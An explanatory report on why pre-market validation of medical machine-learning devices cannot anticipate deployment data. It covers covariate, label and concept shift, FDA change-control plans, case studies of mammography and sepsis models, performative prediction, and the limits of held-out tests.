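# Validating machine learning before approval when deployment data cannot be specified in advance

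## How products are approved and what distribution shift means

Regulators allow some products to be sold only after examining evidence that they are safe and work as their makers claim. In this process, called pre-market validation, the maker tests the product, submits the results and waits for a decision. It works well when the product behaves the same way after sale as it did in the test. It is harder to apply to machine-learning models because developers fit them to examples instead of programming them rule by rule. A model's performance therefore depends on the cases it receives, most of which arrive after the sale. If those cases differ from the test cases, the test results may be a poor guide to how the product performs, even though its code has not changed.

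Medicine already has many such products. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI after release, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 machine-learning devices by June 2026.

### From training data to hospitals

Suppose a company builds a model that reads chest scans and flags those likely to show a certain lung disease. The company gathers 50,000 old scans from four hospitals and pairs each with a trusted answer, called the reference standard, about whether the patient had the disease. The reference standard might come from a biopsy, a panel of radiologists, or the patient's records over the following years. The company sets 10,000 scans aside and trains the model on the other 40,000, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs agree well with the reference standard.

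The 10,000 scans form the held-out test. The model was not trained on them, so it cannot score well by having memorised them. But they come from the same four hospitals and the same years as the training scans. In statistical terms, both sets are samples from one probability distribution, the source distribution. The cases that the model processes in use come from the deployment distribution, and the held-out test contains no sample from it.

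The model gives each scan a score and flags those that score above a threshold chosen by the maker. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free patients whom it does not flag. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms, and most thresholds in breast screening are set to balance the two, according to *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 test scans show the disease. If the model flags 450 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. If it also flags 950 of the 9,500 healthy scans, its specificity is 90% as well.

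*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a real test of this kind, using Google's system for reading mammograms. The researchers ran the system on 115,973 old mammograms from five screening services of Britain's National Health Service, with a reference standard that drew on 39 months of follow-up. The system's sensitivity was 0.541, against 0.437 for the first human reader, and its specificity was 0.943, against 0.952. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 5% beforehand, meaning the largest loss against the human reader that they would accept, and the small drop in specificity fell within it. Both sensitivities look low next to the invented product's 90%. Sensitivity depends on the reference standard, and the long follow-up probably explains much of the difference because it counts cancers that came to light well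 after the scan.

Once the maker of the lung product has its results, it applies for approval. The application has to state an intended use, meaning the purpose, users, population and setting for which the maker wants permission. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* sets out one way to describe intended use, based on how much weight the output carries in a medical decision (whether it informs care, drives it, or amounts to a diagnosis or treatment) and how serious the patient's condition is. Together, these two factors place the software in one of four risk categories. A model that helps a radiologist decide which scans to read first therefore has a different intended use from one that diagnoses the disease by itself, even if the two are the same file.

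Risk and novelty also decide which route a device takes to market. In the United States, a maker can file a 510(k) notification to argue that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device at low or moderate risk, and premarket approval (PMA) is for high-risk devices. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that most AI devices read medical images and took the 510(k) route.

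Once an approved model is in use in hospitals, it matters whether it can change. The FDA's 2019 paper defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. It first learns, for example by adding new cases to its training data, and then updates when the new version is deployed. After an update, it might no longer flag a scan that it flagged before.

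A model that its maker retrains each spring and issues as a new version is still locked, because it does not change between releases. Some writers call such a model "adaptive" too. The 2026 perspective *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* does so, but adds that regulators need to distinguish continuous learning from periodic updates, because the frequency and scope of change affect both the risk and how feasible it is to oversee. *AEGIS* notes that marketed devices are generally locked in practice. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, which describes the Chinese device regulator's rules, reports that devices in China may not continue learning while in clinical use.

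### Three kinds of shift

Write x for the input, here a scan, and y for the outcome, here whether the patient has the disease. The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability of meeting each combination of the two. Distribution shift means that this joint distribution differs between source and deployment:

P_source(x,y) ≠ P_deployment(x,y)

The definition covers every possible difference, which makes it too broad to be of much use alone. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution into parts, and the common kinds of shift correspond to changes in one part while another stays put:

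P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

In the first split, P(x) is the mix of scans that arrive and P(y|x) is the probability of disease given a particular scan. In the second, P(y) is how common the disease is and P(x|y) is the distribution of scans among patients with or without the disease.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of an online machine-learning textbook, gives the example of a program that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then given cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the program was not trained on cartoons. The lung model would face a similar shift at a hospital with much older patients. A model that had learned the right probability for every possible scan would still give correct probabilities there. But real models learn well only where they have plenty of examples,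 and a new mix of inputs can include more of the kinds that were rare in training.

The textbook also describes a startup that its writers once advised, which was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups with near-perfect accuracy because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet, exercise and drinking, but real patients would not differ from healthy men of their own age in those ways. The advisers expected extreme covariate shift and thought that the usual corrections would probably not repair it. According to the textbook, the company wasted a significant sum.

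**Label shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses flu as an example. Flu is more common in some seasons than in others, but a person who has it looks much the same in any month. Label shift is a natural assumption when the outcome causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms or a shadow on a scan.

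The lung model's sensitivity (the probability of a flag given disease) and specificity (the probability of no flag given no disease) depend only on P(x|y), so under pure label shift both stay at 90%. The share of flags that are correct still falls when the disease is rarer. In the test hospitals, where 5% of patients had the disease, 450 of 1,400 flags were correct, or about 32%. In a screening programme where 1% of people have it, the model would flag 90 of the 100 ill people in every 10,000 and 990 of the 9,900 others, so only 90 of 1,080 flags would be correct, or about 8%. A radiologist used to one flag in three being correct would therefore trust the flags too much, even though the sensitivity and specificity in the application still hold. Those two figures could also change, because people in a screening programme may have earlier and fainter disease than patients referred by a doctor,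 which would change P(x|y).

**Concept shift** is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same input now goes with a different outcome. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so a translation system would need to use different names in different places. In medicine, the cause may be a new guideline. If specialists broaden the definition of the lung disease to include milder scarring, a scan that was correctly labeled negative last year is positive this year, but the locked model still classifies it as negative.

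These categories overlap. Label shift generally changes P(y|x) as well. In the screening example, a flagged scan became less likely to mean disease simply because the disease was rarer. Writers usually reserve "concept shift" for cases where the link between input and outcome has changed for some other reason, but not always. Dolin and colleagues define "concept drift" as a change in P(y|x) with the inputs held fixed, but list a change in the outcome's prevalence among its causes. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), on measuring AI devices in real use, uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing.

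Real changes can also fall into more than one category. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points to hidden variables that influence both input and outcome. Smoking could be one for the lung model. A hospital whose patients smoke more would see more damaged lungs and more of the disease. If the scan does not reveal who smokes, the probability of disease given the scan may differ as well. P(x), P(y) and P(y|x) would then all change together, and a correction designed only for covariate shift or only for concept shift would not fix the problem.

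### Why shift is a problem for approval

A model's predictions can get worse when a hospital changes how it records diagnoses, even though the change does not affect who is likely to die. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) used the records of more than 40,000 patients at one American medical centre from 2008 to 2019. They trained models on each year's admissions to predict which patients would die in hospital, then tested every model on every year. The years fell into two groups, before and after the centre moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international list of diagnosis codes, which grew from about 13,000 codes to 68,000. The researchers had merged both editions into common chapters to soften the break, but it was still visible and coincided with worse performance. This is an association,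 and the anonymised dates can be off by a year.

After testing Google's mammography system retrospectively on well over 100,000 mammograms, the researchers ran it in live use at 12 sites on 9,266 cases, without letting it influence care. The installation worked technically, but the data had shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibrating. A large test set evidently doesn't guarantee that a threshold will carry over to live use.

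Device law developed around products for which distribution shift hardly arises. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the American system for tracking devices after sale to hardware such as stents and hip implants. That system tracks deaths, injuries and malfunctions. A locked model used on a different population has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because it still computes exactly what it did when it was approved. The evidence collected before sale has a similar weakness. According to *Validation is not enough*, developers commonly summarise a model's performance on past data in a few overall figures, which others then take as evidence that the model will stay reliable. In its 2025 request, the FDA concedes that such retrospective tests can establish a baseline but "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic,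 real-world environments".

A model's performance can fall because the world has changed, even if the model has not, and fixing the model changes the product. The maker of the lung model could leave it to decline, retrain it on recent scans or move its threshold. After either of the last two, the hospital would be using something the regulator had not examined. The FDA's 2019 paper describes American rules under which a change that significantly affects a device's performance or safety needs a new submission, and the agency expected much retraining on new data to require one. China's regulator always treats a new algorithm as a major change that needs review. It treats retraining on new data as major if performance then differs to a statistically significant degree from the last registered version. Read literally, this covers improvements as well as losses, so the repairs that most clearly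 work are the most likely to need a new application.

The main American response has been to approve some changes ahead of time. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA said that its traditional approach "was not designed for adaptive AI/ML technologies" and proposed that makers could submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the original application, listing future modifications and how they would control them. The paper was a request for comment with no legal force, and the FDA said it might need new powers to carry out the proposal in full. Congress granted the power on 29 December 2022, and under the U.S. Code a change consistent with an approved plan needs no new submission. The FDA had already accepted some plans before then, according to Al-Faruque (2026), *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The agency issued draft guidance for AI devices in 2023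 and a final version in December 2024. It issued the guidance again on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The current text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), covers all three approval routes. On 6 August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators try to align their rules, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The document binds no country and limits planned changes to the product's original intended use, whereas in 2019 the FDA was willing to consider plans that would extend a product to new groups of patients.

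## Why deployment data cannot be listed in advance

To write a change plan, a maker has to say before release how its product may need to change, and so how the deployment distribution may come to differ from the source distribution. Makers can usually predict some of this. The maker of the lung model knows that hospitals replace scanners and that specialists revise their definitions of disease, but it doesn't know when a particular hospital will replace a scanner or how much the new images will change the model's scores. There are also changes that nobody would think to list.

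### Hospitals, equipment and patients outside the sample

The lung model's scans came from four hospitals. Most customers sign up after approval, so at the time of the test the maker has no list of the hospitals that will use the model, let alone scans from them.

Models often do worse at a new site. The usual measure of performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms for radiology, which found that 81% were less accurate on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1.

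Sometimes a program still ranks patients well at a new site, but its decision threshold no longer works. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* describes a retrospective test of Mia, a commercial program that reads mammograms, on 55,916 screenings from three years of the NHS Grampian programme in Scotland. Mia's maker, Kheiron, had fixed in advance the threshold for recalling a woman for further tests. Mia ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but at the preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of them, whereas the service had recalled 5.0%. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers' machines, including those of Grampian's supplier, but had not evaluated it on the machine model Grampian used.

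The researchers then gave Kheiron a sample of local screenings from which to set a new threshold. The monthly recall rate under this threshold still jumped, on different dates for different machines. The image files explained the jumps, since each coincided with an upgrade of the mammography machine's own software. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards, although nobody had altered Mia. The first human reader's rate barely changed. With a separate threshold for each software version, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women in the test portion and caught 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found.

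Kheiron could have learned from an equipment list that Grampian used an untested machine, and could have expected software upgrades, but it could not have measured this upgrade's effect on Mia's scores until someone had taken mammograms with the upgraded software. The study covers one product at one centre, so it doesn't show how often upgrades have effects this large.

Differences between patients are easier to foresee. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group convened by Britain's medicines regulator. It describes a hypothetical program that checks speech for early signs of Alzheimer's disease. The developer trains the program on native English speakers from one region, and when doctors use it nationally, it flags healthy people whose accents were not in the training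 data. Any developer could have predicted the accents, but not the number of false alarms. Such differences can also appear within one city. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, which covers 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto, found significant shifts linked to demographics, type of hospital, source of admission and laboratory assays.

### Changes over time

According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and measurements keep changing. Some of these changes can be anticipated, because health services usually announce a new edition of diagnosis codes before hospitals adopt it, and committees publish their new guidelines. A developer who follows these announcements can expect concept shift around a known date, but must wait for new data to measure its size.

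Other changes happen unannounced. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of the light boxes that clinics use for eye tests. The bulbs dim with age, so patients' recorded visual acuity changes even if their eyes do not. A developer could anticipate this, but is unlikely to know how old the bulbs are in each clinic.

Missing and late data may matter more than changes in the patients. *Validation is not enough* followed four prediction systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment, during which nobody changed the models, their thresholds or their intended uses. The study examined ranking and calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. The calibration slope should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme,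 with high risks set too high and low ones too low.

| System and task | AUROC before deployment | AUROC from month 6 | Calibration slope before deployment | Calibration slope from month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration of inpatients | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D: adverse outcomes, predicted from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

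In the first six months, systems A and B still ranked patients nearly as well as before, but their calibration was already slipping. More and more of their expected inputs were missing when the model ran, mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. Measures of missing data, delay and other workflow changes accounted for a further 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration slope, depending on which system the analysis left out. Changes in the patient population accounted for 5% to 7%. These are associations from one organisation, and the systems are anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check what happened. Still, the result suggests that a developer who describes only the future patients leaves out much of what will change. Before release, the developer would have known which inputs the model needed and that hospitals sometimes record them late, but nobody could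 have known how the staff of a particular ward would be filling in their notes two years later.

### Conditions too rare to sample

Suppose one patient in 20,000 has an unusual condition that looks like the lung disease on a scan. The maker's 50,000 scans would include two or three such patients on average, and the 10,000 test scans would have a 61% chance of including none. If 200 hospitals then buy the model and each runs 10,000 scans a year, the model will process scans from about 100 of these patients every year.

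The maker can look up how common a known condition is and ask specialist centres for examples. But the condition might cause model errors only in patients with a metal implant, or only on one make of scanner, and there are too many such combinations for anyone to list them all or collect examples of each.

Cases of a common disease can also become rare when something else changes, such as the imaging equipment. The service detected 450 cancers in the Grampian screenings, but only 66 were on images from the upgraded machines. That was too few for a stable threshold, so the researchers had to supply Kheiron with 35 more. A larger sample would not help with diseases that do not exist yet. For example, a developer who finished collecting data in 2018 could not have included a patient with COVID-19.

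### Users who depart from the plan

Each hospital decides who sees a model's output, when they see it and what they do next, whatever the approved intended use. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) separates the use of a model from the clinician's decision and from the treatment the patient then receives. Practice can differ at each step, so the same model with the same threshold can lead to different outcomes in two hospitals. Generative models leave even more room for unplanned uses because users can type any request.

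Developers of ordinary prediction models can at least ask when users will need the prediction. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns hospitals about models that draw on clinicians' own actions, such as the tests they have ordered. Such a model may look accurate on complete records but fail early in a patient's stay, before clinicians have acted.

The Epic Sepsis Model had this problem, among several others. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, made by the electronic health records supplier Epic Systems, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had developed the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published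 an external validation on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

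Distribution shift probably explains only part of that gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. The Michigan team also left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, which matters because the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation of 77,000 hospitalised adults. The model seemed accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, by which time their clinicians already suspected it.

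Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in external validations of the first version. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a comparison of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and other illnesses were more common.

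Before release, Epic could have checked its billing-code labels against clinical criteria and tested the model on predictions made before doctors ordered treatment. It had a better excuse for not using Sepsis-3, the current international definition of sepsis. The company told Becker's Hospital Review in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the model's first version.

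Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in 2022. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. The second version uses a different algorithm and the Sepsis-3 definition, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. But to catch 60% of the patients with sepsis, the threshold had to be 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, on a scale of 0 to 100. Between 13% and 26% of the patients above the threshold had sepsis. So even with local tuning, Epic could not have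 set one threshold that worked the same way everywhere.

### Predictions that change the outcome

The second version's alerts may have affected the test of its accuracy. Under Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, a patient counts as having a suspected infection if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt a clinician to do both, so the patient's record may meet the definition of sepsis because of the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, which is some reassurance, but the older model had already been raising alerts at the same sites.

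Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome that it is meant to predict. They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people act on that model. The performative risk is the model's average error on the distribution that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

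Here Z is a case, with its input and outcome, and ℓ is the error on that case. In this formula, choosing a different θ also changes the distribution, whereas in ordinary machine learning the distribution stays fixed while the developer looks for the best θ.

The main example from Perdomo and colleagues is a bank that charges higher interest to applicants who seem likely to default, which makes default more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a risky group would default at the ordinary rate. For every 10 points by which the predicted risk exceeds 50%, the bank raises the interest enough to add 3 points to the true risk. A model trained on old loans predicts 60%, and 63% of the group then default. After retraining, the model predicts 63%, and 63.9% default. After more rounds, the prediction and the default rate both settle at about 64.3%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model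 performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces gives back the same model.

Stability doesn't necessarily make borrowers better off or minimize the model's error. In this example, a model that predicted 75% would have a lower average squared error, because it would raise the default rate to 67.5%, and outcomes are easier to predict the further their probability is from one half.

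Retraining may also never converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges if the error function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point) and small changes to the model cause small enough changes in the distribution. Without all of these conditions, convergence is not guaranteed. The error functions of neural networks are generally not convex, so the proof does not cover most models that analyze medical images.

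In medicine, acting on a prediction can make it wrong or make it come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. If staff give extra help to high-risk patients, fewer of them return and the predictions turn out too high. When a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and the patient dies.

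A prediction of this second kind can do harm while its accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model of six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who benefited most no longer receive it. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and that when everyone received treatment, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survived for six months. Without treatment, only 20% of the fast group survive. The groups' survival rates are now further apart, so the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71, and a hospital that looked only at the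 AUROC would conclude that deployment had gone well.

Developers can foresee that doctors will act on their models, since that is normally why hospitals buy them. They may also be able to guess whether those actions will make the predictions come true or prevent them from doing so. But before release they cannot sample D(θ), the distribution the model will produce in use. Past records, however many are collected, come from a hospital that used no model or a different one. Even one observed rollout may be a poor guide to the next, because hospital staff may come to trust a model more over time or tire of its alerts. Perdomo and colleagues do not account for such changes, since they assume that the same model always produces the same distribution. Simulations in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* show that successful treatment of flagged patients can also make a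 good model appear to be failing when it is measured after release.

### Speed, severity and recurrence

Developers can generally prepare better for slow changes than for abrupt ones. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that a gradual drift, such as a change in the age of the population, might take 5 to 10 years, and an abrupt one days or weeks. A developer can often see a slow trend in old records and project it forward, and someone monitoring the product has time to notice if the projection is wrong. Before an abrupt change, a developer can usually do no more than decide how to respond.

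The start of the COVID-19 pandemic abruptly changed the conditions in which Epic's first sepsis model was used. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts at hospitals in four health systems and aligned the dates to each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many.

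The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been justified. How foreseeable this change was depends on how precisely one describes it. A developer in 2015 could have listed "epidemic" as a possible change, but would have been much less likely to list a one-third drop in hospital patients together with a 43% rise in the number of sepsis alerts.

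Severity is harder to anticipate than speed, partly because it has no single unit. Rotalinti and colleagues mention a fall in AUROC, a rise in calibration error, and the number of patients whose care would change. These measures can disagree, because under covariate shift a model may still rank patients correctly while many more of them cross the threshold for treatment. A small change can also matter in one use and not in another. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared a model retrained every week with one that was never retrained. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was about 3 percentage points with retraining and 5 without. That difference may hardly matter to a nurse deciding which child is more likely to need a bed, but it could mislead a manager who adds up the risks to forecast how many beds the hospital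 needs. The direction of a change also matters, because a fall in sensitivity does different harm from a fall in specificity.

Recurring shifts are easier to anticipate. Flu returns every winter, so a developer with several years of records already has examples of the shift and can test the model on each season separately. Past examples of irregular events are less helpful, even when the events recur. Manufacturers will keep upgrading mammography software, but a developer cannot tell from Grampian's experience with one version how large the effect of the next will be.

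### Models that kept working

A shift in the data does not always harm a model. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* used 275,900 mammograms to simulate screening in which an AI system replaced one of the two human readers. The human-AI pair was at least non-inferior to the two human readers on every measure, at every site and for every manufacturer's equipment. For some sites and manufacturers, it was better on recall rate and specificity. The simulation used past human opinions, and a human still read every case, which may have compensated for some of the AI's errors.

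Models can also remain useful for years. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* studied a model that uses information collected at emergency triage to predict which patients a hospital will admit. The researchers trained it on data from 2016 and 2017 and tested it unchanged on records from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly above the 0.860 on the training data, despite a dip mainly between 2020 and 2022. It was less reliable for predicting bed numbers, where its average daily error rose from 0.04 to 7.42, although the first figure was measured on the training data and would be low anyway. Retraining every six months raised the AUROC to 0.893, so the unchanged model had lost some of its ability to rank patients, but it still ranked them well.

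Some evidence also comes from live use. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that a hospital warning system stayed stable through September 2025, eight months beyond its planned evaluation, though the paper describes that extension as informal. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* found a statistically significant but modest fall in AUROC when a model that predicts deaths after surgery moved into live use.

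The University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) describes a later evaluation of Mia in Grampian, which covered 10,889 women and found that the program could increase the number of cancers detected by 10.4%.

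## What a test before approval can and cannot prove

Some models fail when their data change, and a regulator would like to know before approval whether a given model will. The main evidence is usually the maker's test on held-out data.

### What a held-out test measures

Write f for the model, and count an error whenever its prediction f(x) differs from the outcome y. The model has one expected error on the source distribution and another on the deployment distribution:

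R_source(f) = probability that f(x) ≠ y for a case from P_source

R_deployment(f) = probability that f(x) ≠ y for a case from P_deployment

The lung model made 1,000 errors on its 10,000 test scans, missing 50 patients with the disease and flagging 950 without it. Its observed error was 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.4% to 10.6%. The interval accounts for chance variation in which scans were tested. It assumes that the scans are independent draws from one distribution, here P_source, so it applies only to R_source. Testing a million scans from the same four hospitals would narrow the interval to about 0.06 percentage points either side of the estimate, but it would still apply only to R_source.

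The difference between the two errors is

R_deployment(f) − R_source(f) = Σ [P_deployment(x,y) − P_source(x,y)]

where the sum runs over every combination of x and y that the model gets wrong. A held-out test contains no information about P_deployment, so it cannot put a number on this difference, however large the test is. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe such a test as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. Testing at a fifth hospital would add a similar contract for that hospital, but not for a sixth.

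### Why unlabelled data do not settle the matter

Makers can sometimes get deployment data without the outcomes. A hospital thinking of buying the lung model could send last month's scans long before anyone knows the final diagnoses. The scans would reveal P_deployment(x), the mix of inputs, but not P_deployment(y|x), the probability of disease given each scan.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) asked when labeled source data and unlabeled deployment inputs are enough to determine a model's accuracy in deployment. To set aside the problem of small samples, they assumed that the analyst knows the whole source distribution, including the outcomes, and the whole distribution of deployment inputs. They proved that, with no restriction on the classifier, this knowledge determines the accuracy if and only if assumptions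 about the shift leave only one possible P_deployment(y|x), the distribution of outcomes given inputs in deployment.

One direction of the proof is easy. If only one P_deployment(y|x) is possible, we can combine it with the known distribution of inputs to get the full joint distribution, and then calculate the error.

For the other direction, suppose that two candidates for P_deployment(y|x), called A and B, both fit everything the analyst knows but differ on some inputs that occur in deployment. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that does worse under A. It predicts health wherever A gives a higher probability of illness than B, and illness wherever A gives a lower one. If A puts the probability of illness for a scan at 70% and B puts it at 30%, the classifier predicts health and is wrong 70% of the time under A and 30% under B. It is more likely to be wrong under A on every input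 where A and B differ, so its total error is higher under A. But the analyst has the same data in either case, so any method will return the same estimate for both, and that estimate must be wrong for at least one of them.

The proof uses a classifier chosen specifically for A and B. For a particular model, the differences between A and B might cancel out, so its error would be the same under both. The result therefore rules out only methods that work for every classifier without an assumption about the shift.

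Suppose that in the source distribution 10% of people are ill, and a finding appears in 90% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. A model that predicts illness whenever the finding is present is 81% accurate there. In deployment, the finding appears in 55% of people instead of 27%. The table gives three possible explanations, with figures per 1,000 people.

| Situation | Finding, ill | Finding, healthy | No finding, ill | No finding, healthy | Accuracy |
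|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 90 | 180 | 10 | 720 | 81% |
| Deployment: label shift | 450 | 100 | 50 | 400 | 85% |
| Deployment: covariate shift | 183 | 367 | 6 | 444 | 63% |
| Deployment: scanner fault | 94 | 456 | 6 | 444 | 54% |

Under label shift, the finding is still present in 90% of ill people and 20% of healthy ones, so 55% of people can have it only if half of all people are ill. Under covariate shift, a person with the finding has a one-in-three chance of being ill, as in the source data, and about 19% of people are ill. In the last row, nobody's health has changed, but a fault makes the finding show up in 38% of the people who would otherwise not have it. This is a kind of concept shift, because the finding is now a weaker sign of illness.

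In all three deployment rows, 550 people have the finding and 450 do not, and unlabelled data can show nothing more. With these same counts, concept shift can produce any accuracy from zero, if everyone with the finding is healthy and everyone else is ill, to 100%, if the reverse is true.

Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves. They state that label shift and covariate shift lead to different errors for every classifier, but the last line of their derivation has a sign error. With the sign corrected, the two errors can be equal for some classifiers. Their argument still holds because it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ.

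Medical knowledge can help to choose between the rows. If the finding is a symptom caused by the disease, such as a cough, label shift is the natural assumption. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) links covariate shift to the opposite case, where the input causes the outcome. That row is therefore more plausible if the finding is a history of smoking. But this reasoning about causes would not reveal a faulty scanner.

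### Importance weighting

With a strong enough assumption about the shift, a maker can calculate deployment error from source data. Under covariate shift, P(y|x) is the same in both places, so the maker can reuse its labelled test cases and needs only to correct their proportions. Importance weighting does this by giving each case a weight:

R_deployment(f) = E_source[w(x) · 1{f(x) ≠ y}], with w(x) = P_deployment(x) / P_source(x)

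Here 1{f(x) ≠ y} equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and E_source is the average over the source distribution. In the example, people with the finding get a weight of 0.55/0.27, or about 2.04, and everyone else gets 0.45/0.73, or about 0.62. The 180 false alarms per 1,000 then count as 367 and the 10 missed patients as 6, which gives an error of about 37%, matching the table.

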